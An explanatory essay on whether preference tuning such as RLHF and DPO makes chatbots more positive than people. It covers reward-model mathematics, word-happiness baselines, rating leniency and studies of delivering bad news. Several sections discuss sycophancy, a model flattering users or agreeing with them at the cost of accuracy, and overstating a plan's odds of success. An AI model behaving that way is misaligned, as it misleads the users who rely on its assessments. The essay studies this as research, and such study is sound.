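# Does preference tuning make language models more positive than people?

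## What the claim says and how preference tuning works

Preference tuning is a stage in making a chatbot. Developers collect judgements of which of two answers to the same prompt is better, then adjust a language model until it tends to produce the preferred kind. Many users find the resulting assistants upbeat. One explanation is that people favour positive answers, and tuning amplifies this preference until models sound or judge more positively than people do. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, give a version of this explanation in which tuning toward answers people prefer favours agreeable, positive language and might inflate how good a model reports a gain would feel. They also suggest that a model could instead acquire a positive skew from human language before tuning.

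### Four things called positivity

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak plan for a meal-kit company. The plan runs out of cash in the seventh month and assumes that one in five website visitors will place an order. A cheerful answer calls the idea exciting, then lists the cash gap and the order rate as things to fix. A neutral answer lists only the two flaws. A blunt answer opens with "this has two serious holes" and then describes them. All three answers give the user the same facts but differ in tone. Valence is psychologists' term for how pleasant or unpleasant people judge a word, text or outcome to be. The cheerful answer has the highest valence.

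When people call a model positive, they may mean that its tone is cheerful or that it places a favourable value on outcomes. Marks and Vollberg study the second by asking models how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from –50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). A model that rated a £10 win at +40 and a £10 loss at –25 would be valuing outcomes favourably, even if its tone was neutral.

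Praise and agreement are another form of positivity. The chatbot might tell the user that the plan is strong, or confirm the user's view of it. Researchers call this sycophancy when it makes the response less accurate. A chatbot can also be too optimistic about facts, for example by giving the company a 60% chance of surviving three years when only 20% of similar companies do. An error like that shows up in calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur.

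An answer can be positive in one of these senses and not in the others. It can give a grim forecast warmly, or overstate the odds of success in a flat tone. If a user writes that a plan is worthless and the chatbot agrees just to go along, the answer is sycophantic but gloomy in tone, and it may be too pessimistic about the facts. We therefore can't infer much about one sense from evidence about another until someone has measured both.

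In its strict form, the claim is about a positive tilt, the extra preference or reward an answer gets for being more positive when its substance is the same. The substance has to be the same because cheerful answers often leave out flaws, so a user who prefers one may like its tone or may like hearing about fewer problems.

### From base model to assistant

Training starts with a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Given the meal-kit plan, a base model may continue the plan or write the kind of reply it might get on a web forum, in whatever tone similar text had in its training data.

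Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, comes next. Developers train the model to imitate good answers to a set of prompts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the examples as a broad set of ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". If those responses are cheerful, the model will learn to be cheerful at this stage, before anyone compares answers for preference tuning. A comparison between a base model and a finished assistant therefore includes the effects of both instruction tuning and preference tuning.

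Teaching a model by imitation has limits because ideal answers are expensive to write, and qualities like tone or politeness seldom have one correct answer to copy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one. So developers collect two answers to the same prompt, from one model or several, and a judge picks the better one. Judges usually follow guidelines that cover several qualities, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Their recorded choices make up the preference data.

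A record of which answer someone preferred contains little information, as an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several chatbots, shows. Somebody asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The person preferred the longer answer, which was more up to date, fuller and more cautious, but we can't tell from the vote which of these qualities mattered.

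#### Turning votes into scores

To learn from many such votes, developers need a rule that connects choices with scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(–d)), where d = score of A – score of B

The right-hand side is the logistic function. If the two scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. A lead of 0.4 gives A about 60% of the votes, a lead of 1 about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these percentages, so a single score has no meaning by itself. A cheerful answer's score is therefore evidence of a positive tilt only if it is higher than the score of a less cheerful answer to the same prompt.

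A reward model, which developers train on preference data, gives any answer a single score. They commonly build it by replacing the final output layer of a pretrained language model with a component that produces one number. Training then adjusts the model to score the preferred answer in each pair above the rejected one. The penalty for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the actual vote. It is about 0.13 when the preferred answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 when it scores two points lower.

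In the simplest case the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and Liu and colleagues note that fitting it is then a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. As in any regression, the weights of closely correlated features are hard to separate. Suppose warmth and accuracy are the only two features, and the warmer answer in nearly every pair is also the more accurate. The votes then don't show how much weight each feature should get, and the reward model may give higher scores for warmth even if no voter cared about it.

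#### Tuning on the scores, or on the votes directly

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Left to itself the process can go wrong, because the reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it has seen. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, normally the instruction-tuned one. What training maximises is, on average over the answers the tuned model writes:

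reward – β × log(probability under the tuned model / probability under the starting model)

The average of that logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The constant β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. If β is 0.1, an answer that tuning has made ten times as likely loses 0.23 points of reward. Tuning pressure, the strength with which tuning favours high-reward answers over staying close to the starting model, is therefore high when β is low. The objective has an exact solution, which can be used to calculate how far a given difference in reward should shift a model's answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) say in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is also needed to preserve variety, because a model tuned for reward alone might produce only one high-scoring answer.

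The same paper introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by multiplying the logarithm in the expression above by β. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these scores into a probability for every recorded vote, and training adjusts the language model to make those votes as probable as possible. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger adjustments for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

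A bias toward positivity in people's votes can reach the model through either RLHF or DPO. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, observe that DPO captures equivalent preference relationships from the data without a separate reward model. To look for the bias after RLHF, researchers can examine the reward model, while with DPO they have to work out the score from the tuned model and the model it started from.

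### Other sources of a model's tone in 2026

In current practice, the judge that ranks the answers is often a language model rather than a person. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls this method, learning from AI feedback, "a major new trend" and describes it as much cheaper than paying annotators. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) contains a typical set of instructions for such a judge. The judge receives the whole constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, a prompt and several candidate answers. It must explain in two or three sentences which answer best fits the principles, and end with that answer's number. The output has the same form as a human vote and can train a model in the same way. The judge is usually a tuned model itself, so human preferences may still affect its rankings indirectly.

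Developers use written specifications of character for more than guiding judges. Anthropic published a new version of its constitution in January 2026 and uses it at several stages of training. Claude uses it to produce conversations, answers and "rankings of possible responses", all of which can train later models. Anthropic also still uses human judges. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, gives the values in the constitution as the aim of post-training (everything after the base model), and also describes crowd workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection". Nobody could tell from the finished model's manner alone whether the constitution or the crowd workers' choices had produced it.

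A developer may also ask for a positive manner on purpose. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their developers' specifications, mentions "expressing empathy or rational optimism" among the traits that such documents set out. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which describes the company's own specification, lists warmth suited to the context among its norms, along with directness and avoiding sycophancy. It treats tone as a default that can change with the context of a conversation, whereas only an explicit instruction may override truthfulness. A warm answer to the meal-kit plan could therefore be what OpenAI intended, but an inflated estimate of the plan's chances could not.

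Other rewards involve no preferences. For mathematics and code, a program can often check an answer by comparing it with a known solution or by running it. Such a checker gives the same reward to a correct solution whether it is cheerful or blunt, so it doesn't directly push the model toward either tone. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) adds that developers may also want to reward style or length. For open-ended tasks, they can use a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. An AI judge scores each criterion, and a program combines the scores into a single reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubrics most useful where nothing external can settle the answer, as with the quality of an explanation. Advice on a business plan is another such case. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026),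 recent technical reports, including DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's, suggest that large-scale training now uses rubric-based and programmatic rewards.

OpenAI says it trains its models with a combination of reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. The relative weights of these signals shape the models' behaviour. If a model released in 2026 is cheerful, human votes are therefore only one of several possible causes. Experiments in which researchers know the preference data and control the tuning can provide much better evidence about the claim than a finished product can.

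### The chain the claim needs

The full claim holds only if people prefer positive answers when the substance is the same, reward models learn this preference, tuning amplifies it, tuned models end up more positive than a human baseline, and the same bias produces flattery, softened bad news and understated risk. Any one of these conditions could be false even if the others are true.

The claim that people prefer more positive answers would be false if judges comparing answers that differed only in tone chose the more positive one half the time or less. Raw voting records cannot test this, because cheerful answers may also be longer or more complete. People might also prefer positive answers when they ask for encouragement but not when they ask for criticism, in which case the claim would hold only for some prompts.

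The claim would fail for reward models if they gave equal scores to answers that differed in positivity but matched in substance. It would also fail, less obviously, if their preference for positive answers didn't come from people's votes. A reward model starts as a language model, and may favour pleasant words because of the text it was trained on before the votes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) offers a useful way to check this by measuring how well a surface feature of an answer predicts the choices of trained preference models, and how well it predicts people's choices. If positivity predicted only the models' choices, their scores could still make a chatbot more cheerful, but human preference would not be the reason.

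Testing whether preference tuning increases positivity requires comparing the same model before and after that tuning. The claim would be weakened if positivity stayed level or fell, if instruction tuning had already produced the whole increase, or if stronger preference tuning brought no further rise. Average positivity can be misleading because tuning might make both strongly positive and strongly negative language rarer. If strongly negative language declined more, the average would rise even though the model had become less enthusiastic.

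A model can become more positive than it was and still be no more positive than people. The human baseline is what people say, rate or decide on the same task as the model, and a model that matched it would contradict this part of the claim. The choice of baseline can determine the result, since everyday language may itself lean positive. Preference votes can't serve as the baseline, because people may prefer answers that differ from the ones they would write. Somebody may like a chatbot's encouraging reply to the meal-kit plan but write a much drier one to a friend. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) distinguishes between how strongly a model favours the answers people prefer and how much probability it gives to the answers people write.

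The link to harm is the hardest part of the claim to establish, because each harm has other possible causes. A model may flatter because it has learned to agree with whoever is asking. A gloomy user is a good test of this, since a generally positive model should contradict that user, while an agreeable one should join in. A model may soften bad news because its specification calls for tact. It may understate a risk because it has not learned the relevant rates, and safety training could instead make it warn too often. This part of the claim would fail if the harms were just as common in models without a positive tilt, or if removing the tilt left the harms unchanged.

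## Setting a human baseline: how positive everyday language is

Before comparing a model with people, a researcher needs to know how strongly everyday language leans positive and which human baseline suits the task.

In 1969 the psychologists Jerry Boucher and Charles Osgood proposed that people everywhere favour the positive when they communicate. They called this the Pollyanna hypothesis, after the optimistic heroine of a 1913 novel. From a few small studies in different cultures, they argued that positive words are probably more common than negative ones, more varied in their uses and easier to learn. Later studies of word lists gave conflicting results, partly because experts had picked the words. The experts' choices determined how many positive words were on each list, so the lists couldn't show how positive ordinary vocabulary is.

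### Rating common words in ten languages

For *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014) assembled 24 corpora in English, Spanish, French, German, Brazilian Portuguese, Russian, Arabic, Indonesian, Korean and Chinese. These large collections of text included books, news, tweets, web pages, subtitles and song lyrics. The researchers took between 5,000 and 10,000 of the most frequent words from each corpus, which gave them about 10,000 words per language.

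Native speakers then saw the words one at a time and rated how each made them feel, from 1 (saddest) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (happiest). Fifty people rated each word, for a total of about five million ratings. The English ratings came from an earlier study, *Positivity of the English language* (Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues, 2012). In that study, "laughter" had the highest average rating (8.50), "terrorist" had the lowest (1.30), and "the" was almost exactly neutral (4.98).

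In all 24 corpora, the median word scored above 5. This tendency for people to rate common words, on average, as more pleasant than neutral is called the language positivity bias. Its size varies a good deal. Averages calculated from the regression lines that Dodds and colleagues published range from about 5.2 for Chinese books to about 6.0 for Spanish web pages. In English, Kloumann and colleagues found that 79% of the 5,000 most common words in books scored above 5, compared with 64% of those in song lyrics.

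To see whether speakers of different languages rate the same words similarly, the researchers used Google Translate to find words that came back unchanged after translation into another language and back, then compared the two sets of ratings. The correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some pairs differed in meaning, such as "lying", which English raters took to mean telling falsehoods, and the Spanish "acostado", which means lying down. The high correlations show that people in different countries feel similarly about the same things. They don't add to the evidence that vocabularies lean positive, because the ratings could match perfectly even if both vocabularies leaned negative.

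Dodds and colleagues also asked whether the positivity was concentrated in the most frequent words. They ranked the words of each corpus from most to least common and fitted a straight line to the happiness scores. They report that the average typically drops by only about 0.1 over 10,000 ranks. Some corpora have steeper slopes. Between the most common word and the 5,000th, the line falls by 0.39 on English Twitter and by 0.48 in Korean film subtitles. In 23 of the 24 corpora, more common words are slightly happier, although in a few, such as German books, the slope is too small to distinguish from zero.

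### The dispute over frequency

Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer (2011), in *Positive words carry less information than negative words*, analysed three established lists of emotional words in English, German and Spanish. The lists were balanced between positive and negative words, but people used the positive words more often. In a letter published in 2015, the same researchers objected that the survey by Dodds and colleagues had pushed the ratings upward, and that they had understated the effect of frequency by using frequency rank.

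The choice between rank and frequency matters because word use is uneven. A word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank (Zipf's law), so the tenth most common word appears about ten times as often as the hundredth. The 100 most common of 5,000 words take up a fiftieth of the axis when words are plotted by rank, but more than half when they are plotted by the logarithm of frequency, as Garcia and colleagues preferred. A trend among the most common words is therefore much easier to see on the logarithmic plot.

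In *Reply to Garcia et al*, Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2015) compare the two sides' analyses of the English books corpus. On the logarithmic frequency scale, a word ten times as frequent as another scores 0.089 higher. On the rank scale, scores fall by 0.15 from the first word to the 5,000th. Both slopes mean that more common words are slightly happier. Their signs are opposite, which Dodds, Clark and colleagues point out, because rank goes up as frequency goes down. If the logarithmic slope held over the same 5,000 words, the difference would be about 0.33, twice the rank-based estimate but still less than the 0.54 by which the average word in the corpus exceeds neutral.

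The reply's best argument is that Garcia and colleagues used a flawed sample of book words. They took the merged English word list, which includes words that are common only on Twitter, and looked up how often each appears in books. Their data therefore include "lolz" and "bieber" as book words but omit many rarer words that do appear in books. Beyond about the 5,000th rank, the list covers less and less of the vocabulary, and nobody knows how the gaps affect the slope. The argument for using rank is less convincing if the aim is to learn about whole texts, because the few most frequent words take up only a small part of the rank scale but make up a large part of what people write.

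The complaint about the survey was that raters answered by clicking on cartoon faces, and people tend to see an unsmiling face as slightly negative. Garcia and colleagues compared the English scores with those from a similar survey by the psychologists Amy Warriner and Victor Kuperman, and the medians for the words in both surveys differed by only 0.07. Dodds and colleagues add that raters received written instructions saying that 5 was neutral. They also note that an older survey that used cartoon figures had a lower median than Warriner and Kuperman's, when it should have had a higher one if the objection were right.

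Common vocabulary is still positive on average, since an error of 0.07 can't account for an average half a point above neutral. The bias is not strictly independent of word frequency, but Dodds and colleagues had only called it "largely" or "strongly" independent, and they concede "minor deviations". Some reward models score frequent words highly, but slopes this small suggest that such a preference alone would add only a little positivity.

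### How far the finding reaches

Ten languages are a small sample for a "universal" claim. In *More on “language as a vehicle for happiness”* (2015), on the site Languages of the World, a linguist objects that the sample covers about 0.2% of the world's languages and only five language families. Six of the ten languages are Indo-European, all from the Germanic, Romance or Slavic branches. None of the ten is spoken mainly by hunter-gatherers or nomadic herders, which is unsurprising because the study needed large electronic collections of text.

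The objection is fair, and it weakens any claim about human nature based on these data. It matters less for testing a chatbot in English, because the English result comes from four very different corpora and doesn't depend on the Korean results. But researchers shouldn't use the English baseline to test a chatbot in Chinese, and testing in a language outside the ten would require new ratings.

The same linguist complains that words are only a small part of language. This complaint is more serious here, because people rated the words in isolation and chatbots write sentences.

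### Positive words in negative reviews

Aithal and Tan (2021), in *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*, used two standard dictionaries to count positive and negative words in reviews of restaurants, films, hotels, research papers and products such as car parts and pet supplies. Even the negative reviews contained more positive words than negative ones in every dataset, although the difference was statistically uncertain for one set of short film-review snippets.

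One reason is that people often complain by negating something good. They more readily write that a room was "not clean" than that it was dirty. In the negative reviews of research papers, negations came before positive words, as in "not clear" or "not convincing", about 20 times as often as before negative words. Boucher and Osgood had noticed that negative prefixes also attach more often to positive stems, as in "unhappy", than to negative ones, as in "non-violent".

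But writers directly negate only 11.3% of the positive words in the negative reviews. To catch less direct negation, such as "nor is the food great", Aithal and Tan trained a language model to tell positive reviews from negative ones and applied it to single sentences. Of the sentences in negative reviews that contained a positive word, the model classed 65.1% as negative. The researchers infer that writers negate most of these positive words in some way.

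Negation alone may be too simple an explanation. One of the paper's examples is a diner who was "excited to try this place and was so disappointed", which is negative without negating "excited". The model classed 73.1% of all sentences in the negative reviews as negative. It classed sentences with a positive word as negative somewhat less often, and about a third of them as positive. Much of the pattern is probably due to negation in a broad sense, and the rest to contrast and some real praise. The model was also trained on whole reviews, so it may be less accurate on single sentences.

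Aithal and Tan also report a reviewer's suggestion that people rating a word without context may think of its nicest meaning. Someone who sees "pretty" alone, for example, will probably think of "a pretty face" rather than "a pretty bad idea". If raters do this, part of the language positivity bias comes from how people rate words rather than how they use them.

### Scoring a polite rejection by hand

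Researchers often measure the positivity of a text by averaging the ratings of its words. The formula that Dodds and colleagues use is:

average happiness = Σ (count of word × score of word) / Σ (count of word)

The sums include each distinct word in the text that has a score. This is called a bag-of-words method because it ignores word order.

Suppose the founder of the meal-kit company applies to a small-business fund and receives this reply:

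> Thanks. We enjoyed the interesting ideas. We haven't approved the award because of the lack of profit. Best wishes.

The word scores first appeared with *Temporal Patterns of Happiness and Information in a Global Social Network* (2011), and a copy posted online by chriddyp lists the happiest of them. In the order of the text, the 19 words score 7.40, 6.38, 8.02, 4.98, 7.52, 7.16, 6.38, 3.82, 7.20, 4.98, 7.86, 5.00, 4.94, 4.98, 3.16, 4.94, 7.66, 7.18 and 7.20. They total 116.76 and average 6.15, so by this measure the founder's news is good.

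The courtesies account for only part of this. Without them, the refusal "We haven't approved the award because of the lack of profit" still scores 5.54, which is above neutral. Only "haven't" and "lack" are clearly negative, and they are outweighed by "approved", "award" and "profit", even though the sentence says the founder has no approval, award or profit. The acceptance "We approved the award because of the profit" would score 6.13, slightly below the polite rejection.

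Researchers often leave out neutral words to get a clearer signal. Dodds and colleagues dropped every word scoring between 3 and 7 when they traced the mood of *Moby Dick* and two other novels. Doing the same here makes the problem worse, because "haven't" and "lack" both fall in the excluded range, leaving only nine pleasant words that average 7.47.

The method wasn't designed for texts this short. According to the scoring software's page on PyPI, a public library of programs, a difference should be treated as meaningful only with at least 10,000 words. If a chatbot's answers are 200 words long, that means pooling 50 of them for each condition. Pooling evens out chance differences in wording, but it won't remove an error that occurs in every text, such as scoring a polite rejection as good news.

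Large samples have misled researchers in this way. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* compares the language of tweets from US counties with happiness in those counties as measured by Gallup polls. Tweet scores based on the same word ratings had a correlation of –0.07 with the poll results, so counties with happier words were, if anything, slightly less happy. This mismatch was largely due to a few very frequent words, such as "lol", "love" and "good", and removing words like these raised the correlation to 0.16. A rise in a chatbot's word score after tuning could likewise come from a few stock phrases, so a careful test should list the words that contributed to the rise.

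### Choosing what to compare a model with

The human baseline could be any of five things.

| Baseline | What it consists of | Example for the rejected application |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Average score of common words, each counted once | The average word in English books: 5.54 |
| Running text | Average score of the words people write, counting every repetition | Ordinary English tweets: 5.86 |
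| Writing on the same task | What people write when they get the model's prompt | Rejections that the fund's staff would write |
| Judgement of the same outcome | How good or bad people think an event is | How unhappy people expect a founder to be about the refusal |
| The truth | What actually happens | The share of similar companies that survive three years |

Vocabulary has the strongest evidence of any baseline but is the least useful for judging a chatbot. It counts "the" once, although "the" may be one word in twenty on a page, and it doesn't account for how people combine words. Dodds and colleagues warn that their finding doesn't mean all texts lean positive. The last tenth of *Moby Dick* is far gloomier than the first quarter, with words like "die", "poor" and "evil" appearing more often, and the novel's mood sometimes drops below neutral.

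Running text comes closer to what a chatbot produces, but there is no single figure for it. The tweets in the table come from *Gauging the happiness benefit of US urban parks through Twitter*, which compared them with tweets posted from inside city parks, which averaged 5.96. Such averages also depend on how researchers treat neutral words, so a model's text needs the same treatment as the human text. The rejection scores higher than both sets of tweets either way, at 6.15 with every word counted and 6.69 without the words that score between 4 and 6. Tweets are also the wrong baseline for a grant rejection, because people mostly write them for other purposes.

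The plain refusal happens to score 5.54, the same as the average word in English books. Suppose a chatbot's refusals averaged 5.54, while the fund's staff, given the same applications, wrote refusals that averaged 5.2. The chatbot would match the vocabulary baseline and still be more positive than people on this task. The baseline averages words from happy and sad occasions, so it doesn't show how positive a refusal should be. A chatbot could also match it across all its answers by being too positive about bad news and not positive enough about good news, because the two errors would cancel out.

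For claims about tone, the right comparison is therefore human writing on the same task. This takes more work, because people have to receive the same prompt, facts and intended reader as the model. The choice of people also affects the baseline. A fund's staff who are trained to write warm letters will provide a warmer baseline than a group of friends would, and a chatbot could be more positive than the friends but less positive than the staff. Because word scores have trouble with negation and politeness, it is safer to have readers judge the finished texts, without knowing who wrote them, than to rely on the scores alone.

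Researchers may not need the texts to test how favourably a model values events. They can ask people and the model the kind of rating question that Marks and Vollberg use. If people rated a rejection at –30 and the model rated it at –10, the model would be too positive about it.

The truth is a separate baseline from what people say, because people can be wrong too. If 20% of companies like the founder's survive three years and most people would guess 50%, a chatbot that estimates 40% is less positive than people but still too optimistic. If most people would guess 10%, a chatbot that estimates 20% is more positive than people but correct.

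## Allowing for how people rate and how they take criticism

People often grade one another generously, but that doesn't show that they will favour cheerful answers from a chatbot, because a generous rater may give high marks to cheerful and blunt answers alike. Research on bad news and criticism is more relevant, but its results are mixed.

### Leniency at work and online

Leniency is the tendency to give higher marks than are deserved. It is hard to measure because nobody knows exactly what mark an employee deserves. Researchers can instead compare raters who are told that their marks will affect pay or promotion with raters who are told that the marks are only for research or training. If the first group gives higher marks for similar work, the purpose of the rating probably explains the difference.

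*Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) combined 22 experiments of this kind, with a total sample of 57,775. Marks were 0.32 standard deviations higher on average when they had consequences. The gap was 0.41 in real workplaces but only 0.09 in laboratories. It was 0.40 when managers rated their staff and 0.09 when staff rated their managers. Results varied a good deal, and a few experiments found lower marks when pay or promotion was at stake.

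Jawahar and Williams suggest that managers may inflate these marks to avoid an argument, get a raise for somebody they like, or encourage a poor performer. People paid to judge a chatbot's answers have little reason to do any of this, since no colleague's raise depends on their marks. The laboratory result is probably the better guide to how labellers rate, and it suggests little leniency of this type.

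The gap also differed by rating form. It was 0.34 on ordinary scales and 0.18 on forced-choice forms, which employers adopted to stop raters from inflating marks. Only three of the experiments used forced choice, and the difference could easily be due to chance, so this is weak evidence that leniency shrinks when people have to choose, as they do in preference voting. The tasks also differ, since raters using a forced-choice form pick which of several statements best describes one employee, whereas preference voters compare two answers.

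Online ratings have grown more lenient over time. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large website where employers hire freelancers and rate them from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect scores rose from 33% to 85%.

The freelancers might have improved, so the researchers compared the stars with employers' written comments. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. The researchers also trained a statistical model on early comments to predict stars from the text. Comments became more favourable over the years, but by less than the stars did, and the researchers attribute more than half of the rise in ratings to inflation.

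The website also asked employers for a private rating. Among those who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% gave four or more stars in public. After ten months the website began to publish averages of the private ratings, grouped so that freelancers generally couldn't tell who had given which score. Private ratings immediately began to rise, while the tone of the comments changed little. Employers seem to have been reluctant to damage somebody's chances of finding work. Fear of an angry freelancer can't easily explain the rise, because the employers were still nearly anonymous.

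High ratings don't always mean raters are lenient. In *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb*, Zervas, Proserpio and Byers found that 94% of Airbnb properties had an average of at least 4.5 stars in 2015, compared with 26% of hotels on the travel site TripAdvisor. But the figure for holiday rentals on TripAdvisor was 84%, so much of the difference may come from the type of accommodation. Ratings may also be high because guests choose places they expect to like.

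### Why equal leniency disappears in a comparison

Suppose two answers to the meal-kit plan, one cheerful and one blunt, describe the same flaws equally well and each deserve three stars. The table shows how four raters would judge them if we use stars as scores in the Bradley–Terry formula.

| What the rater does | Cheerful answer | Blunt answer | Expected votes for the cheerful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
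| Gives each answer what it deserves | 3.0 | 3.0 | 50% |
| Adds one star to both | 4.0 | 4.0 | 50% |
| Adds one star to the cheerful answer and 0.6 to the blunt one | 4.0 | 3.6 | 60% |
| Takes 0.6 from the cheerful answer and one star from the blunt one | 2.4 | 2.0 | 60% |

Inflated star ratings do not show that pairwise votes favour positive answers, because a tilt appears only when raters treat positive and negative answers differently. The rater who adds one star to both answers is as generous as the employers of 2015, who gave "terrible" work an extra star, but has no positive tilt because the extra star cancels out in the formula. The rater in the last row is harsh but still favours the cheerful answer.

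Leniency can still damage preference data if developers infer which answer a rater prefers from star ratings. Suppose one answer deserves 4.2 stars and another 4.6. If a lenient rater adds a star to each, both reach the top of the scale and look equally good. This hides the difference in quality, but it favours the cheerful answer only if that answer was the weaker one.

### Bad news and the people who bring it

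In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested whether people are reluctant to pass on bad news. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes the experiment. While a participant was working on a task, an experimenter came in and announced that another participant should call home for either good or bad news. The other participant, who was secretly working with the researchers, arrived a little later.

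Of the 36 people, 35 mentioned the message. When the news was good, 82% also said so, but when it was bad, only 26% did, even though the other person asked whether they knew anything more. Rosen and Tesser named this reluctance the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages".

People's reluctance to share bad news seems to depend on facing the person it affects. In a 1972 experiment by Tesser, Rosen and Mary Conlee, only half of the participants told the affected person about bad news, but 85% told a neutral third party what kind of news had come. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine accidentally seeing a close friend's exam result. On a scale from 1 to 7, their reluctance to share it averaged 5.44 if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. Fear of distressing the friend predicted this reluctance much better than fear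 of blame did.

Imagined situations are weak evidence about behaviour, but *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* reports a field experiment. The researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities, as if someone had lost them. Strangers returned more of the cards with good news than of those with bad news. This difference appeared only when the message was important, and it did not appear in Madrid.

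A sense of duty may weaken the effect. Head and colleagues had students play managers whose job was to pass on budget decisions. They expected the students to deliver refusals by memo or telephone, but the students most often chose face to face.

The MUM effect applies to people sending a message, and somebody who votes on two answers isn't sending either of them. It may matter more in instruction tuning, where someone writing an ideal answer might imagine the founder reading it and soften the criticism. Labellers might also favour softer criticism if they choose the answer they would feel comfortable sending, but guidelines that ask for an honest assessment should reduce this.

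Users who vote on answers to their own questions are the ones receiving any criticism or bad news in those answers. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments in which people tended to dislike those who brought them bad news. *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes the first. A research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether a participant would win an extra $2, then handed it to a colleague to read out. Participants who lost rated the colleague as less likeable than winners did, although the colleague had no influence on the draw.

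In another study, people imagined visiting a hospital for the result of a skin biopsy. When the result was bad, they had a lower opinion of the nurse who gave them the news, but not of the nurse who was there to schedule the next appointment. Some participants also suspected messengers of wanting the bad outcome. Those who guessed wrong in a bet about a newspaper headline thought the assistant who told them had been hoping they would lose.

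These experiments compare good news with bad news, but testing for a positive tilt requires comparing answers that give the same news in different tones. If both answers tell the founder about the cash gap, any dislike of the messenger should affect both and cancel out, just as equal leniency does. If only the blunt answer mentions the gap, the two also differ in substance, so a vote for the other one is weak evidence about tone.

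John and colleagues found that people disliked messengers less when they knew the messenger's motives were kind, which suggests how a preference for tone might arise. A founder may take a warm tone as a sign of good will, and so dislike an answer that points out the cash gap less if it is warm than if it is cold. This is an extrapolation from human messengers, and people may not think of a chatbot as having motives.

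### Reasons to favour the critic

Other findings suggest that negative answers have advantages too. Negativity bias is the tendency for negative things to affect people more than equally strong positive things. In an experiment by Felicia Pratto and Oliver John, people saw personality traits printed in different colours and named the colour as quickly as they could. They took longer when the trait was negative, apparently because its meaning distracted them, and they later remembered more of the negative traits. Bad traits also count for more than good ones when people form an impression of somebody. One explanation is that people expect good behaviour, so they find bad behaviour more revealing.

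For the same reason, the founder might pay more attention to "this has two serious holes" than to "what an exciting idea", and find it more informative. But negativity bias affects how much weight people give something, not whether they like it. An insulting phrase could lose an answer more votes than a compliment would win. The bias could help or hurt a critical answer, depending on whether readers see the negative words as useful information about the plan or as a fault in the answer.

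Teresa Amabile's 1983 paper "Brilliant but Cruel" gives a clearer reason to expect raters to favour critics. According to Progress Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023), Amabile edited *New York Times* book reviews to be either positive or negative, and participants judged the negative reviewers to be more intelligent. The same page says an earlier article by Amabile found that people gave more negative ratings when their audience had higher status than they did. Labellers who know that an employer will check their work might therefore choose the more critical answer to appear discerning.

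A judgment can seem intelligent and still be wrong. In *A Festschrift for Teresa Amabile*, Justin Berg proposes that optimistic judges may be more accurate about creative ideas, and offers some initial evidence. A labeller who prefers the harsher response to a business plan could also be making a mistake.

Amabile's result seems to conflict with a study by John and colleagues in which people judged messengers of bad news to be less competent. A likely reason is that Amabile's participants read criticism of someone else's book, whereas participants in the messenger studies received, or imagined receiving, bad news that concerned them. Neither set of experiments tested this explanation. If it is correct, the same blunt answer could seem perceptive to a paid labeller and unpleasant to the founder.

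### Judging an answer about someone else, or about yourself

A labeller who reads the founder's prompt has no money in the company and works from guidelines. The labeller has nothing to lose if the chatbot criticises the plan, but may not be able to tell whether the criticism is fair. The founder knows the business better and will suffer the consequences if the chatbot misses a flaw, but also wants the plan to be good. It isn't obvious whose ratings would favour positive responses more.

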